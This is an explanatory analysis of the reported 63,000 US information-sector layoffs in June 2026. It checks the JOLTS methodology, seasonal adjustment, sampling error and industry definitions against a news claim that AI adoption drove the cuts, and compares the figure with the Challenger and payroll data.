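# The 63,000 US technology layoffs of June 2026 and the claim that they funded automation

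## Where does the figure of 63,000 come from, and what does it count?

The figure of 63,000 technology layoffs is an official estimate of how many people US employers in the "information sector" dismissed in June 2026. It comes from the Job Openings and Labor Turnover Survey (JOLTS), a monthly sample survey by the US Bureau of Labor Statistics (BLS). In August 2026, news outlets began reporting it as a count of people let go by the technology industry. They said companies were cutting staff because artificial intelligence could do the work, or to free up money for automation.

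Scott (2026) made the claim in *AI Surge Drives Tech Sector Layoff Rate To 20-Year High*, published on 8 August in the Foreign Policy Journal, an online news outlet. Scott reports that the information sector's layoff rate rose 0.7 percentage points to 2.3% in June, with 63,000 people let go. Scott ranks that total third-highest since April 2020 and adds that the six-month average rate had reached 2.0%, the second-highest on record. In the opening sentence, Scott blames the job losses largely on the adoption of AI "across major corporations". Scott later distinguishes automation that replaces workers directly from companies moving money out of wages and into AI infrastructure, but sets the distinction aside because either way fewer people have jobs. That may be true for the people laid off, but as explanations for the layoffs these are separate claims that need separate evidence.

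Scott credits the figure to JOLTS. The Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Job Openings and Labor Turnover* (2026), released on 4 August with estimates for June, includes a table of layoffs by industry without seasonal adjustment. It lists 43,000 layoffs in the information sector in June 2025, 43,000 in May 2026 and 63,000 in June 2026, with rates of 1.5%, 1.6% and 2.3%. The rise from 1.6% to 2.3% matches the 0.7 points Scott reports, so the story's figures almost certainly come from this table.

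Wiseman's Associated Press story on the same release, *US job openings slip to 7.4 million, but labor market remains resilient* (2026), reported national layoffs little changed at 1.8 million. The information sector accounted for less than 4% of that total, but its layoff rate of 2.3% was the highest of any industry in the table, just ahead of professional and business services at 2.2%. The rate for the whole economy was 1.0%.

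### How the survey arrives at the number

The figure of 63,000 is a BLS estimate, not a direct count of people leaving their jobs. It comes from a random sample of about 21,000 public and private workplaces across the economy. A workplace (officially an "establishment") is generally a single location, so a company with offices in nine cities has nine workplaces. BLS draws most of the sample from a register that is based on unemployment-insurance records and covers about 95% of payroll jobs. It first sorts the workplaces by region, industry, size and type of owner, so that the sample includes some of each.

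Each month the sampled workplaces report how many people were on the payroll in the pay period that includes the 12th, how many jobs were open on the last business day, and how many people joined and left during the month. Departures fall into three categories: quits; layoffs and discharges; and "other separations", which covers retirements, deaths, departures through disability and transfers to another site of the same firm.

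BLS then scales these reports up. It gives each sampled workplace a weight, roughly the number of similar workplaces it stands for, and corrects for workplaces that did not answer. Next, it adjusts the weights so that the weighted headcount matches the one from the Current Employment Statistics, a much larger monthly survey of payrolls. If the sampled workplaces in some group represent 90,000 jobs after weighting but the payroll survey shows 100,000, BLS multiplies the weights by 100/90, and an estimate of 900 layoffs becomes 1,000.

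BLS estimates part of the final figure without reports from workplaces. New workplaces take about a year to reach the register, so BLS models their hires and departures from the pattern of earlier years and adds them in. It also adjusts the JOLTS figures towards the payroll survey's, a correction it calls alignment. Hires minus departures should equal the change in the number of people on payrolls, but the two surveys have diverged in the past.

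The figure of 63,000 is a provisional estimate with a margin of error. The Bureau of Labor Statistics (BLS) marked its June figures as preliminary and had revised its estimates for that month by 1 September, when it published the next edition of *Job Openings and Labor Turnover* (2026).

The layoff rate is simple by comparison. BLS divides the month's layoffs and discharges by employment and multiplies by 100. Running the division backwards gives the size of the workforce that the 63,000 people left:

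63,000 ÷ 0.023 ≈ 2,740,000 jobs

BLS rounds the rate to a tenth of a point and the layoffs to the nearest thousand, so the two figures are consistent with total employment of about 2.66 million to 2.82 million. According to June payroll data from the Department of Labor (2026), the information sector had 2,791,000 jobs before seasonal adjustment, which is within that range. The 2.3% is therefore a percentage of the jobs in one statistical sector, which has fewer than 2% of the country's jobs.

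The 63,000 figure is not seasonally adjusted. Most industries have some yearly employment pattern. Shops, for example, take on staff for Christmas, and schools shed them in summer. BLS estimates this pattern and removes it to produce "seasonally adjusted" figures, which readers can compare from one month to the next. The 0.7-point rise comes from comparing the unadjusted 63,000 with May's 43,000, so it combines any usual June change with whatever was new in June 2026. In its summary of the adjusted figures, BLS said layoffs "changed little in all industries".

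June 2025 is a fairer comparison for a raw number because it falls at the same point in the year. Layoffs rose by 20,000, or 47%, between the two months. But quits in the sector fell from 44,000 to 31,000, so total departures rose only from 92,000 to 97,000. Layoffs' share of departures rose from 47% to 65%.

### What the information sector contains

US statistics sort workplaces by their main activity, under a scheme called the North American Industry Classification System. JOLTS has used the 2022 version since its data for January 2023. The information sector in that scheme takes in businesses that produce and distribute information and culture, together with those that transmit or process data. Film studios and phone companies belong to it as much as search engines do. The payroll data from the Department of Labor divide the sector into six parts, here without seasonal adjustment:

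| Part of the information sector | Jobs, June 2026 | Share of sector | Change since June 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Publishing, including software | 905,700 | 32% | −5,800 |
| Telecommunications | 572,500 | 21% | −24,300 |
| Computing infrastructure, data processing and web hosting | 461,600 | 17% | −20,200 |
| Broadcasting and content providers | 337,200 | 12% | −5,200 |
| Film and sound recording | 333,700 | 12% | −35,000 |
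| Web search, libraries, archives and other information services | 180,200 | 6% | −1,000 |
| Whole sector | 2,791,000 | 100% | −91,000 |

Several of these lines combine old and new businesses. The largest includes publishers of software, newspapers, magazines and books, and the payroll table does not separate them. Streaming services and social networks are classed as "content providers" and counted in the same line as radio and television stations. Another line combines search engines with libraries.

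Film and sound recording has an eighth of the sector's jobs but more than a third of its losses over the year. Axios (2026) reports that the sector had lost 370,000 jobs by August 2026, about 12% of its 2022 peak, and that film and music also accounted for roughly a third of that longer decline. Axios points to the end of the boom in streaming content, mergers and production moving out of the United States. It adds that telecoms and traditional publishing have been shrinking for a long time.

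How many of the 63,000 were technology layoffs depends on which part of the information sector they came from, but in JOLTS, BLS publishes layoffs only for the sector as a whole. The official tables allow only a rough estimate, which assumes that layoffs were spread across the sector in proportion to jobs. On that assumption, computing infrastructure and web search, the categories closest to what most people mean by technology, would account for about 14,500 of the 63,000. Adding all of publishing and broadcasting, including newspapers and radio stations, would bring the total to about 42,500. The assumption is doubtful, though. Much film work runs from project to project, and a whole crew can leave the payroll at once when a shoot ends, so film may well produce more than its share of layoffs even in an ordinary month.

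The information sector excludes much of what people call the technology industry. The largest group it leaves out is computer systems design and related services, the firms that write custom software and run other companies' IT. They employed 2,366,600 people in June, nearly as many as the whole information sector, but they count as professional and business services. Makers of computers and electronics, with 1,002,600 jobs, count as manufacturing. Of those jobs, 372,700 are in semiconductors and other components and 100,600 are in computers and related equipment.

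The system classifies workplaces, not companies, so a single large firm can be counted in several industries. Online retailers count as retailers, and their warehouses as warehousing. Amazon's warehouses are therefore outside the information sector, but its cloud-computing sites are probably in it. A software company's head office can also be outside the sector, because offices that mainly manage other parts of a business have their own category.

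The 63,000 also excludes two other groups, whatever industry their workplace is classified under. JOLTS counts agency staff, outside contractors and consultants under the business that formally employs them. If a software company ends a contract for 500 agency workers, it reports no layoffs for them, and any layoffs are counted at the agency, which is in another sector. The survey covers only the 50 states and the District of Columbia, so it also leaves out engineers whom a US company dismisses in Bangalore or Dublin.

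### Technology, major companies, redundancies

Scott follows a common habit in calling the information sector "tech". A month earlier, The Straits Times' *Tech, finance sectors in US losing 28,000 jobs monthly show AI impact* (2026) used the same shorthand for payroll data on the information and financial sectors. The label is misleading because the figure covers television stations, cinemas and phone companies but leaves out chipmakers and IT contractors.

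These errors do not cancel out, and a reader cannot tell how far 63,000 is above or below the true number for technology. Nobody knows how many of the layoffs were at broadcasters and studios, and layoffs at IT firms and chipmakers are counted within the totals for much larger sectors. The *Challenger Report* (2026), from Challenger, Gray & Christmas, a firm that helps laid-off staff find new jobs, tries to count cuts by technology employers and gives a far smaller figure of 15,503 for June. But it counts announced cuts rather than departures, so the gap between the two figures does not by itself show that either is wrong.

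The phrase "major corporations" has even less support. The JOLTS sample covers workplaces of every size, including those with fewer than ten employees. BLS publishes layoffs by workplace size only for the private sector as a whole, not for each industry. Even a breakdown for the information sector would measure the size of the site, not the company, so a large company's small regional offices would count as small workplaces. Large companies may have made most of the 63,000 layoffs, but the survey cannot confirm it.

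Scott fills the gap with a list of company announcements, but the list doesn't match the official figure well. Scott counts Oracle's 21,000 job cuts as one-third of the sector's losses for the quarter, but 21,000 is one-third of 63,000, the estimate for June alone. May and June together came to 106,000, not counting April. The 21,000 is also about 13% of Oracle's worldwide workforce, while the survey covers only the United States. Microsoft, also on the list, announced its cuts in July, and JOLTS counts people in the month they leave the payroll. Cisco makes network equipment, which the classification treats as manufacturing. These companies did cut jobs, but it isn't known how many of those jobs are among the 63,000.

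The rate is sometimes called the "redundancy rate", the natural translation for a British reader, but it covers more than redundancies. In British usage, a redundancy means that the employer no longer needs the job. The Bureau of Labor Statistics defines layoffs and discharges as all involuntary departures that the employer initiates. That includes permanent layoffs and dismissals that follow a merger, downsizing or closure, which most people would call redundancies. It also includes people fired for misconduct or poor work, temporary layoffs of more than seven days, and short-term or seasonal staff whose jobs have ended, whether or not the employer expects them back next season.

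The survey counts departures, including some where the employer fills the same job again within weeks. After seasonal adjustment, employers in the information sector hired about 81,000 people in June, while about 90,000 left for all reasons. The payroll data also show the sector losing 9,000 jobs that month, though the surveys agree partly because of the alignment step. Saying that the sector "cut 63,000 jobs" confuses the number of people employers dismissed with the number of positions that disappeared. The net loss of positions was about a seventh of that figure.

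Every industry has some of these dismissals every month, in good years and bad. The information sector had 43,000 in June 2025. At most, the excess over a normal month could therefore be linked to AI, not the full 63,000 in June 2026.

JOLTS does not show what caused that excess. Employers report a single number for layoffs and discharges, and BLS does not ask whether the cause was a merger, a lost contract, a bad quarter, a new AI system or a plan to spend the money on data centres. The total that BLS publishes combines workers let go when a studio finishes a series or a phone company closes a call centre, a reporter fired for plagiarism, and engineers cut so that a software company can buy chips.

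Scott's evidence about motive comes from two other sources. Oracle said in its annual report that its adoption of AI has led to workforce reductions, and according to Challenger, Gray & Christmas, employers cited AI for 31% of the cuts announced in June. Both are worth considering, but they reflect what employers said about cuts of their own choosing, some of them abroad or in other industries. Neither shows why any of the 63,000 departures in the official estimate occurred.

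## Was June a real jump, and was it a twenty-year high?

Layoffs in the information sector were high in June 2026, but the rise since May was within the survey's margin of error. June was not a twenty-year high, because the layoff rate had been higher that January. The first half of 2026 gives better evidence of a change. The rate averaged about 2% a month, compared with 1.0% to 1.3% in the first halves of the previous four years.

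### How much of the rise was seasonal?

The table below gives the sector's layoffs with and without seasonal adjustment. It combines the Bureau of Labor Statistics releases of 4 August and 1 September. Two rows have gaps because each release lists five months of adjusted figures but only three of unadjusted ones.

| Month | Unadjusted layoffs | Unadjusted rate | Adjusted layoffs | Adjusted rate |
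|---|---|---|---|---|
| June 2025 | 43,000 | 1.5% | 41,000 | 1.4% |
| March 2026 | – | – | 60,000 | 2.2% |
| April 2026 | – | – | 55,000 | 2.0% |
| May 2026 | 43,000 | 1.6% | 44,000 | 1.6% |
| June 2026, first estimate | 63,000 | 2.3% | 56,000 | 2.0% |
| June 2026, revised | 61,000 | 2.2% | 54,000 | 2.0% |
| July 2026, first estimate | 36,000 | 1.3% | 40,000 | 1.4% |

Between May and June, the unadjusted figure rose by 20,000 and the adjusted figure by 12,000. The 8,000 difference is BLS's estimate of the usual rise between those months. BLS calculates it with a program that uses moving averages to measure how far each calendar month usually lies above or below the rest of the year.

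The adjusted figure of 56,000 is an estimate of what June would have looked like without its usual seasonal pattern, not a count of actual layoffs. It is the figure to compare with May, and on that basis the rate rose by 0.4 percentage points, not the 0.7 that Scott reported. The unadjusted series has an advantage for comparing June with the previous June because it doesn't depend on a seasonal model.

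June also looks much less exceptional in the adjusted series. Layoffs were lower than in March, and the rate was the same as in April. June looked like a jump because layoffs were low in May. When the May figures came out, the accounting and consulting firm KPMG (2026) noted that information layoffs had eased for a second straight month after spiking in March.

The seasonal adjustment could hide part of a real increase. BLS re-estimates the seasonal pattern every month with the newest figure included, so an unusually high June can raise the estimate of a normal June. The adjustment took 2,000 off the June 2025 figure and 7,000, a larger share, off the June 2026 figure. The underlying rise may therefore have been somewhat more than 12,000.

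### Could the rise be an accident of sampling?

A sample gives a slightly different answer from a full count, depending on which workplaces it includes. This "sampling error" is a bigger problem in a small sector. The information sector has fewer than 2% of US jobs, so if BLS sampled in proportion to jobs, at most about 420 of the 21,000 workplaces in its sample would be in that sector. If one of them represents 50 similar workplaces and lays off 100 people, the estimate goes up by 5,000, even if the other 49 laid off nobody. BLS screens for outliers, but no screen can reliably separate a one-off report from the first sign of a trend.

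BLS measures the likely size of this error with the standard error, which is roughly the typical gap between a sample's estimate and the true value. Its usual margin is 1.65 standard errors on either side of the estimate, a range that should contain the true value 90% of the time. BLS calls a change over time statistically significant only if it exceeds a minimum set by the same 90% standard. If layoffs had stayed the same, sampling error alone would produce a change that big only about one time in ten.

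The Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Layoffs and discharges estimated rate and level changes* (2026) lists the smallest monthly changes that would be statistically significant in May. For the information sector, these are 0.7 percentage points in the rate or 20,000 in the number of layoffs. June's adjusted rise was 0.4 points and 12,000 layoffs, well short of both. The May minimums are a fair guide to June because BLS updates its standard errors only once a year, and its summary of the June figures is consistent with them.

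With a margin of 20,000, the true change between May and June could have been anything from a fall of 8,000 to a rise of 32,000. The best single estimate is still a rise. Failing the test means that the survey can't rule out no change, not that nothing changed. The test can also miss large changes in a sector this small. Layoffs would have had to rise by 45% from May's level to pass it, compared with about 14% for the whole economy.

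A revision to May accounts for some of June's apparent rise. BLS first estimated that layoffs in the sector fell by 4,000 in May, from 55,000 in April, which puts its original May figure at about 51,000. It lowered its May figure to 44,000 in the release that gave June's 56,000. Measured from the original May figure, June's rise would have been about 5,000 instead of 12,000.

The year-on-year rise comes closer to being statistically significant. The minimum significant change is 0.8 points or 23,000 layoffs in both the April and September tables from the Bureau of Labor Statistics (BLS). Unadjusted layoffs in June were 20,000 higher than a year earlier, which is below the minimum, but the rate was 0.8 points higher, which equals the minimum after rounding. A tie doesn't seem to be enough, because in April the rate for accommodation and food services rose by 0.4 points against a minimum of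 0.4, and BLS did not mark it as significant. The September revision then put June below both minimums, with a year-on-year rise of 0.7 points and 18,000 layoffs.

The sector's layoff rate was 0.9 percentage points higher in April 2026 than in April 2025, and it had 25,000 more layoffs. Both increases were statistically significant, and no other industry in that table had a significant rise in its rate. April therefore provides clearer evidence than June of a year-over-year rise in layoffs, though it attracted far less attention.

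That result could still be due to chance, because BLS runs the test on more than 25 industry groups, and in an average month two or three could pass through luck alone. A pass is more likely to reflect a real increase when the neighbouring months are also high, as they were in the spring. Indeed Hiring Lab, the research arm of the job-search site, found that the information sector's layoff rate rose from 1.3% in March 2025 to 2.4% in March 2026, the largest increase of any sector.

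Small rises can also add up to a large one even if none is statistically significant on its own. The Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Layoffs and discharges estimated rate and level changes* (2025) put the June 2025 rate half a point above June 2024, less than the 0.8 points needed for significance. The rise from June 2025 to June 2026 also fell short. But the unadjusted rate rose from 1.2% to 2.3% over the two years, and sampling error can't easily explain a difference of 1.1 points.

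None of these tests covers the errors that arise when workplaces don't reply, reply late or make mistakes. A larger sample would not fix those errors.

### What happened after June?

On 1 September, after receiving more reports, BLS lowered its June estimate to 61,000 unadjusted and 54,000 adjusted. This small revision left the adjusted rate at 2.0%. BLS also raised its estimate of June layoffs across the whole economy by 19,000.

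Unadjusted layoffs in the sector fell to 36,000 in July 2026, the same number as in July 2025, and the rate was 1.3%, compared with 1.2% a year earlier. Seasonally adjusted layoffs fell by 14,000 to 40,000. If June was the start of a new wave of layoffs, it did not last into July.

However, the fall in July was no better established than the rise in June. The declines of 0.6 points and 14,000 layoffs were both below the minimum for statistical significance. The Bureau of Labor Statistics mentioned a significant drop in layoffs that month only in finance and insurance. Anyone who dismisses the June rise as noise therefore can't consistently treat the July fall as proof that the trouble was over.

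By September, layoffs in the information sector were again above the previous year's level. The Bureau of Labor Statistics estimated 8,000 more than in September 2025 and a rate 0.3 points higher, which implies a rate of about 1.8%, but neither change was statistically significant. Layoffs in the whole economy fell by a statistically significant 223,000 over the same period, so the information sector was at least not sharing in the general improvement.

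The 1 December release extended the national figures to October. Irwin (2026), in *White-collar opportunities drive job openings*, reported that hiring and layoff rates held steady across the economy. In the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Layoffs and Discharges* (2026), the national layoff rate fell from 1.1% in June to 1.0% in September and October.

June's figures may still change. When the Bureau of Labor Statistics publishes its January data each year, it revises up to five years of estimates to reflect better employment counts and new seasonal factors. It published the January 2026 data on 13 March, so the next revision should come in early 2027.

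### Was it a record?

Scott's headline calls the layoff rate a 20-year high, which is wrong for June's own rate. YCharts' *US Layoffs and Discharges Rate* (2026), a financial data company's copy of the unadjusted series, lists 2.5% for both January 2022 and January 2026, above June's 2.3%. Scott also ranks the 63,000 as the third-highest total since April 2020, which implies at least two months with higher totals in roughly the past six years.

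Scott's figure for the six-month average is more interesting. News reports put it at 2.0%, the second-highest on record and above the levels of 2001 and 2008. The average can be rebuilt from the monthly rates:

- **January and February:** 2.5% and 2.0%, from YCharts' copy of the series.
- **March:** 2.2%, the adjusted rate, standing in for the unadjusted one.
- **April:** 2.2%, which is April 2025's 1.3% plus the 0.9-point rise in BLS's year-on-year test.
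- **May and June:** 1.6% and 2.3%, from the June release.

(2.5 + 2.0 + 2.2 + 2.2 + 1.6 + 2.3) ÷ 6 = 12.8 ÷ 6 ≈ 2.1%

This is slightly higher than the reported figure, but the gap is too small to matter. An unadjusted rate of 1.6% in March would close it, and later revisions to the other months could too. The adjusted rates for March to June average 1.95%, so about 2% looks right with or without adjustment.

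January is often a heavy month for layoffs in this sector, so the fairest comparison is with the first halves of other years. These averages come from the same unadjusted rates:

| January to June | Average monthly rate | Lowest month | Highest month |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2022 | 1.1% | 0.3% | 2.5% |
| 2023 | 1.3% | 1.0% | 2.0% |
| 2024 | 1.0% | 0.7% | 1.3% |
| 2025 | 1.3% | 1.1% | 1.5% |
| 2026 | 2.1% | 1.6% | 2.5% |

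A single month is a poor guide, as the first row shows. The rate reached 2.5% in January 2022, higher than in June 2026, but fell to 0.3% in February and averaged an unremarkable 1.1% over the half-year. In 2026, by contrast, the high months came one after another, and even May, the lowest, had a higher rate than any month in the first half of 2025.

Averaging several months reduces sampling error because one month's sample may catch too many layoffs and the next too few, so the errors partly cancel. If the errors in different months were independent, averaging six months would divide the margin of error by the square root of six, or about 2.4. The smallest significant year-on-year change would then fall from 0.8 points to about 0.3. The errors are not fully independent, because many of the same workplaces report month after month, so the minimum is higher than 0.3. But the rise between the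 first half of 2025 and the first half of 2026 was about 0.8 points, which would be in doubt only if the errors hardly cancelled at all.

Longer averages show the same thing less dramatically. Poleg describes overall US layoffs as relatively stable and the information sector as "the more unusual part of the picture" in *Layoffs, trailing 12 months*, a chart that adds up each year's layoffs to remove the seasonal pattern. The sector's monthly rate, as used above, averaged about 1.7% in the year to June 2026, up from 1.3% the year before. The first half of 2026 was also clearly worse than the tech layoffs of late 2022 and early 2023, when the highest six-month average was 1.5%, from August 2022 to January 2023.

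The comparison with earlier decades is less secure. "On record" means since December 2000, when the sector's series begins in the archive of the Federal Reserve Bank of St. Louis. Technology shares had peaked nine months earlier, so the survey missed the start of the dot-com collapse. The one higher six-month average was almost certainly in 2020, when the pandemic closed cinemas and stopped film production. If the average was above its 2001 and 2008 levels, no other period is an obvious candidate. Scott's choice of April 2020 to start the monthly ranking also suggests that the higher average was in 2020.

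That makes "twenty-year high" an odd description even of the average, because 2020 is well within the last twenty years. "The highest outside the pandemic" would be closer, if the ranking is right. The ranking could easily be wrong if the averages are close. Even if we generously assume that the survey's errors are independent, two six-month averages must differ by about 0.3 points before we can tell them apart. The industry classification also changed in 2023, so the sector was defined slightly differently in 2001.

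If layoffs in the first half of 2026 did match or exceed those of 2001, the sector went against a long national decline in layoffs. *Layoffs Have Been Declining for Over 50 Years*, an analysis by the consultancy Edgeworth Economics, found that US employers laid off 37% more people per employee in the early 2000s than between January 2022 and April 2026. The information sector's long-term average layoff rate is 1.18% a month in YCharts' data, close to the national rate in 2026. In the first half of 2026, the sector's rate was nearly twice that.

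The average has since started to fall, to about 1.9% for February to July. This calculation replaces January's 2.5% with July's 1.3% and includes the revised figure for June.

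## Do other measures show the same wave of layoffs?

Other measures show that technology layoffs rose in the first half of 2026, but they don't show a surge in June. Employers announced 83% more technology job cuts in the first half than a year earlier, but announced cuts fell by more than half from May to June. The information sector lost about as many jobs in June as in a typical month of the past year. Even in JOLTS, about as many people left jobs in the sector in June 2026 as in June 2025.

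### Fewer people left by choice

Total departures from the information sector rose only slightly between June 2025 and June 2026, with or without seasonal adjustment, because quits fell as layoffs rose. In the adjusted figures, departures went from 88,000 to 90,000, while quits fell from about 42,000 to 31,000. By June 2026 employers were dismissing nearly two people for each one who quit.

In its September release, the Bureau of Labor Statistics lowered the June 2026 figures to 85,000 departures and 28,000 quits. By these figures, slightly fewer people left the sector's employers than in June 2025, and fewer than the 88,000 who left in May, so the total alone shows nothing unusual in June.

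BLS treats the quits rate as a measure of how willing or able workers are to leave their jobs. In June it was 1.0% in the information sector, half the rate for the whole economy.

Fewer resignations can lead to more layoffs. Suppose a company with 1,000 employees wants to cut 30 jobs. If 20 people resign and the company doesn't replace them, it has to dismiss 10. If only 12 resign, it has to dismiss 18, which is 80% more, although it is cutting the same number of jobs. Across the sector, quits fell by 11,000 and layoffs rose by 15,000, so the drop in quits could account for much of the rise in layoffs if employers would have left most of those 11,000 jobs unfilled.

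Layoffs may also reduce quits. People who see colleagues lose their jobs may be reluctant to give up their own, and someone who expects to be dismissed has a reason to wait for severance pay. JOLTS can't separate these effects, but its July figures offer a small clue. Layoffs that month were 40,000, almost the same as the 39,000 of July 2025, yet quits were 10,000 lower. Low quitting was therefore not just a reaction to an unusual number of layoffs in the same month.

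The September release also gives the sector's hires and job openings, again with seasonal adjustment:

| Month | Job openings | Hires | Quits | All departures | Hires minus departures |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| July 2025 | 157,000 | 70,000 | 36,000 | 81,000 | −11,000 |
| April 2026 | 82,000 | 78,000 | 26,000 | 83,000 | −5,000 |
| May 2026 | 72,000 | 79,000 | 32,000 | 88,000 | −9,000 |
| June 2026, revised | 89,000 | 73,000 | 28,000 | 85,000 | −12,000 |
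| July 2026, first estimate | 96,000 | 68,000 | 26,000 | 70,000 | −2,000 |

Employers in the sector hired 68,000 people in July 2026, only 2,000 fewer than a year earlier, and more than 68,000 in each of the three months before. But the sector's job openings fell by 39% over the year to July, while openings in the whole economy rose by about 3%. Openings in July 2025 may have been unusually high, which would exaggerate the fall, but they were below 100,000 in every month from April to July 2026.

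Hires can stay steady while openings fall because BLS counts openings only on the last business day of the month. A job that an employer advertises on 3 June and fills on 20 June adds one hire and no openings. Employers in the sector made about 0.45 hires for each month-end opening in July 2025 and 0.71 a year later. They may be filling jobs faster because more people apply, or they may have stopped advertising jobs they were in no hurry to fill.

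The BLS hiring figures also include employees who return after a layoff of more than seven days and those who transfer from another site. BLS does not count positions reserved for these people as job openings, which must be open to outsiders and for work that could start within 30 days. The fall in openings may therefore matter more than the steady number of hires to a laid-off worker looking for a new employer.

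### Announced cuts peaked in May

Announced technology job cuts fell by 59% in June, the month when JOLTS layoffs rose. Challenger, Gray & Christmas counted 38,242 announced cuts in May and 15,503 in June. James (2026) reported in *US tech layoffs record single-highest month in two years* that the May total was the sector's largest since 2024.

Challenger, Gray & Christmas' technology total for the first half of 2026 was 139,156, up 83% from a year earlier, but that pace faded quickly. The firm's *August Challenger Report* (2026) gave a total of 6,103 for August, the lowest monthly total of the year up to then. The firm's November total was 6,949, down 44% from November 2025, which brought the total for the year to 178,450.

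Subtracting the running totals from one another gives the cuts announced in each part of the year:

| Period | Technology cuts, 2025 | Technology cuts, 2026 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| January to June | about 76,000 | 139,156 | +83% |
| July and August | about 26,000 | 15,970 | −39% |
| September to November | 51,297 | 23,324 | −55% |
| January to November | 153,536 | 178,450 | +16% |

Compared with a year earlier, technology employers announced far more cuts in the first half and about half as many from July to November, which left the total for the year up 16%. When the story of the 63,000 layoffs appeared in August, new announcements were already at their lowest of the year.

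The outside count and JOLTS agree best for the first half of the year. The information sector's average monthly layoff rate was about 60% higher than in the first half of 2025, and announced technology cuts were 83% higher. These figures come from different methods, so a quirk of the JOLTS sample is unlikely to explain both.

The match is weaker when the industries are more alike. Challenger, Gray & Christmas lists telecommunications and media separately from technology, but the official information sector includes them. Announced cuts in both fell sharply between the first eight months of 2025 and the same months of 2026:

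- **Technology:** from 102,239 to 155,126, up 52%.
- **Telecommunications:** from 19,629 to 7,446, down 62%.
- **Media:** from 13,729 to 4,908, down 64%.
- **All three:** from 135,597 to 167,480, up 24%.

The combined rise is less than half the rise for technology alone. The combined group still doesn't exactly match the official sector, but the comparison suggests that technology companies, rather than phone companies or newsrooms, were behind the increase in announcements. This gives the "tech" label in the news reports some support that JOLTS alone can't provide.

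Technology also led all industries in announced hiring, with plans for 19,751 new jobs from January to August, about one for every eight announced cuts. That ratio makes the sector look worse than it was because companies publicise far less of their hiring than their large layoffs. Employers in the information sector hired 73,000 people in June alone.

### What each measure counts

The totals differ partly because they answer different questions:

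| Measure | What adds to the total | Area | Which employers | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| JOLTS layoffs | An employer dismisses someone | United States | A sample of information-sector workplaces of every size | IT contractors and chipmakers |
| Payroll survey | Employers have more or fewer staff than the month before | United States | A larger sample of the same kinds of workplace | Dismissals where the employer refills the job |
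| Challenger, Gray & Christmas | An employer announces a cut | US-based employers | Companies that the firm classes as technology | Cuts that employers don't announce |
| Layoffs.fyi and TrueUp | A layoff becomes public | Worldwide | Companies that each website treats as technology | Layoffs that nobody reports |

JOLTS can count a single dismissal at a software company with eight employees, which would never appear in a list of announced cuts. The exchange operator CME Group (2026) describes the Challenger report as a count of layoff announcements that draws on mass-layoff data from state labour departments. Such a count is more likely to include large cuts than small ones.

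Small, unannounced dismissals therefore help explain why the JOLTS figure for June is so much higher than the Challenger figure. The gap does not mean companies concealed 47,500 layoffs.

Layoffs.fyi and TrueUp are websites that build their totals company by company, mainly from press reports and public statements. They are a poor check on a US estimate because they cover layoffs worldwide. If a California-based company cuts 1,000 jobs, 600 of them in India and Ireland, a worldwide tracker adds 1,000 to its total. JOLTS can count at most 400, and fewer if some of those 400 people work at sites outside the information sector. The trackers' totals can also change by thousands depending on whether an online retailer or a carmaker's software division is classified as a technology company.

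*Tech Layoffs 2026* (Gonzales, 2026) reports that layoffs had affected 196,000 technology workers by 23 October. The Challenger total was fairly close, at about 171,500 by the end of that month, but the two may cover different people. A list that includes cuts abroad but misses small US ones can end up near another total by accident.

### Did May's announcements become June's departures?

A delay between announcing job cuts and carrying them out could explain why the two series differ. If a software company announces 1,000 US job cuts on 20 May and the employees leave on 10 June, Challenger, Gray & Christmas counts all 1,000 in May. JOLTS counts them in June, if its sample represents the company correctly. Delays like this would make announcements peak in May and layoffs in June, as they do in the figures.

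The explanation is plausible because most large cuts involve some delay. The federal WARN Act generally requires US employers with at least 100 staff to give 60 days' notice of a mass layoff. Some companies keep people on the payroll for those 60 days, even if they no longer work, while others end their employment sooner and compensate them.

But May's announcements could explain June's layoffs only if many of the affected employees left within a few weeks. An employee who received 60 days' notice on 20 May would leave the payroll around 19 July. If most companies had kept staff for the full notice period, the increase should have come in July, but that month's adjusted layoffs fell to 40,000.

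The unadjusted JOLTS figure for June 2026 was 20,000 higher than in June 2025, a difference later revised to 18,000. Unless other dismissals fell, that increase could include only about half of the 38,242 cuts announced in May. The rest must have come later, in other industries, abroad or not at all.

Some announced cuts take years. In November, Procter & Gamble said it would reduce its product-supply workforce by 20% to 30% by 2030. CME Group cautions that the Challenger report doesn't separate cuts by scheduled date, so cuts planned for the next decade count the same as layoffs next week. A company can also scale back its plan or reach its target through resignations instead of layoffs.

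One month of high announcements followed by one month of slightly higher layoffs is weak evidence that the two are linked, particularly when the rise in layoffs was within the survey's margin of error. A proper test would require following individual companies from the announcement to the day staff left, and knowing which of their sites belonged to the information sector, but JOLTS publishes no figures for individual employers.

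### Payrolls fell, but not especially in June

The payroll survey is a better guide than JOLTS to whether the sector is shrinking. It covers about 119,000 businesses and government agencies with some 622,000 worksites, and its sample includes about 26% of all US payroll jobs, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *The Employment Situation* (2026). Because the sample is far larger than that of JOLTS, one company's bad month is much less likely to look like a trend. The two surveys aren't fully independent, however.

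Measured by information payrolls, June was an ordinary month in a long decline. Payrolls fell by 9,000, close to the average loss at the time of about 8,000 a month.

August was much worse, with BLS first estimating that the sector lost 23,000 jobs and later revising this to 21,000. Those losses can't be the June layoffs appearing late. The survey counts staff around the 12th of each month, so August's change covers roughly mid-July to mid-August. Anyone who left in June had already dropped out of the count by July.

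The decline then slowed. The Bureau of Labor Statistics (BLS) initially put the losses at 11,000 in September and 1,000 in October. Wolf Street's *Where Are the Jobs?* (2026) reported on 4 December that the sector gained 1,000 jobs in November. The sector's total loss from September through November was 7,000, so BLS had revised the combined September and October losses from 12,000 to about 8,000.

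The sector had 2.74 million jobs in November, 109,000 fewer than a year earlier and about the same as in 2015. Axios put the loss from the 2022 peak to August at 370,000. Adding the 7,000 brings the total to about 377,000, still roughly 12% of the peak. Any job losses in June were a small part of a decline that had lasted nearly four years.

Technology employment began falling about a year after technology shares started to collapse in March 2000, and it kept falling for about a decade, according to Wolf Street. Wolf Richter, who writes the site, also argues that many information workers now do similar work at workplaces that official statistics put in other categories. If so, the payroll figures overstate how much technology work has disappeared.

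Former information workers may have moved to other industries, but the industry totals can't confirm it. Professional and business services, which include IT contractors, gained 197,000 jobs over the year to November. The category also includes lawyers, accountants, cleaners and agency staff, so its growth doesn't show where former information workers went.

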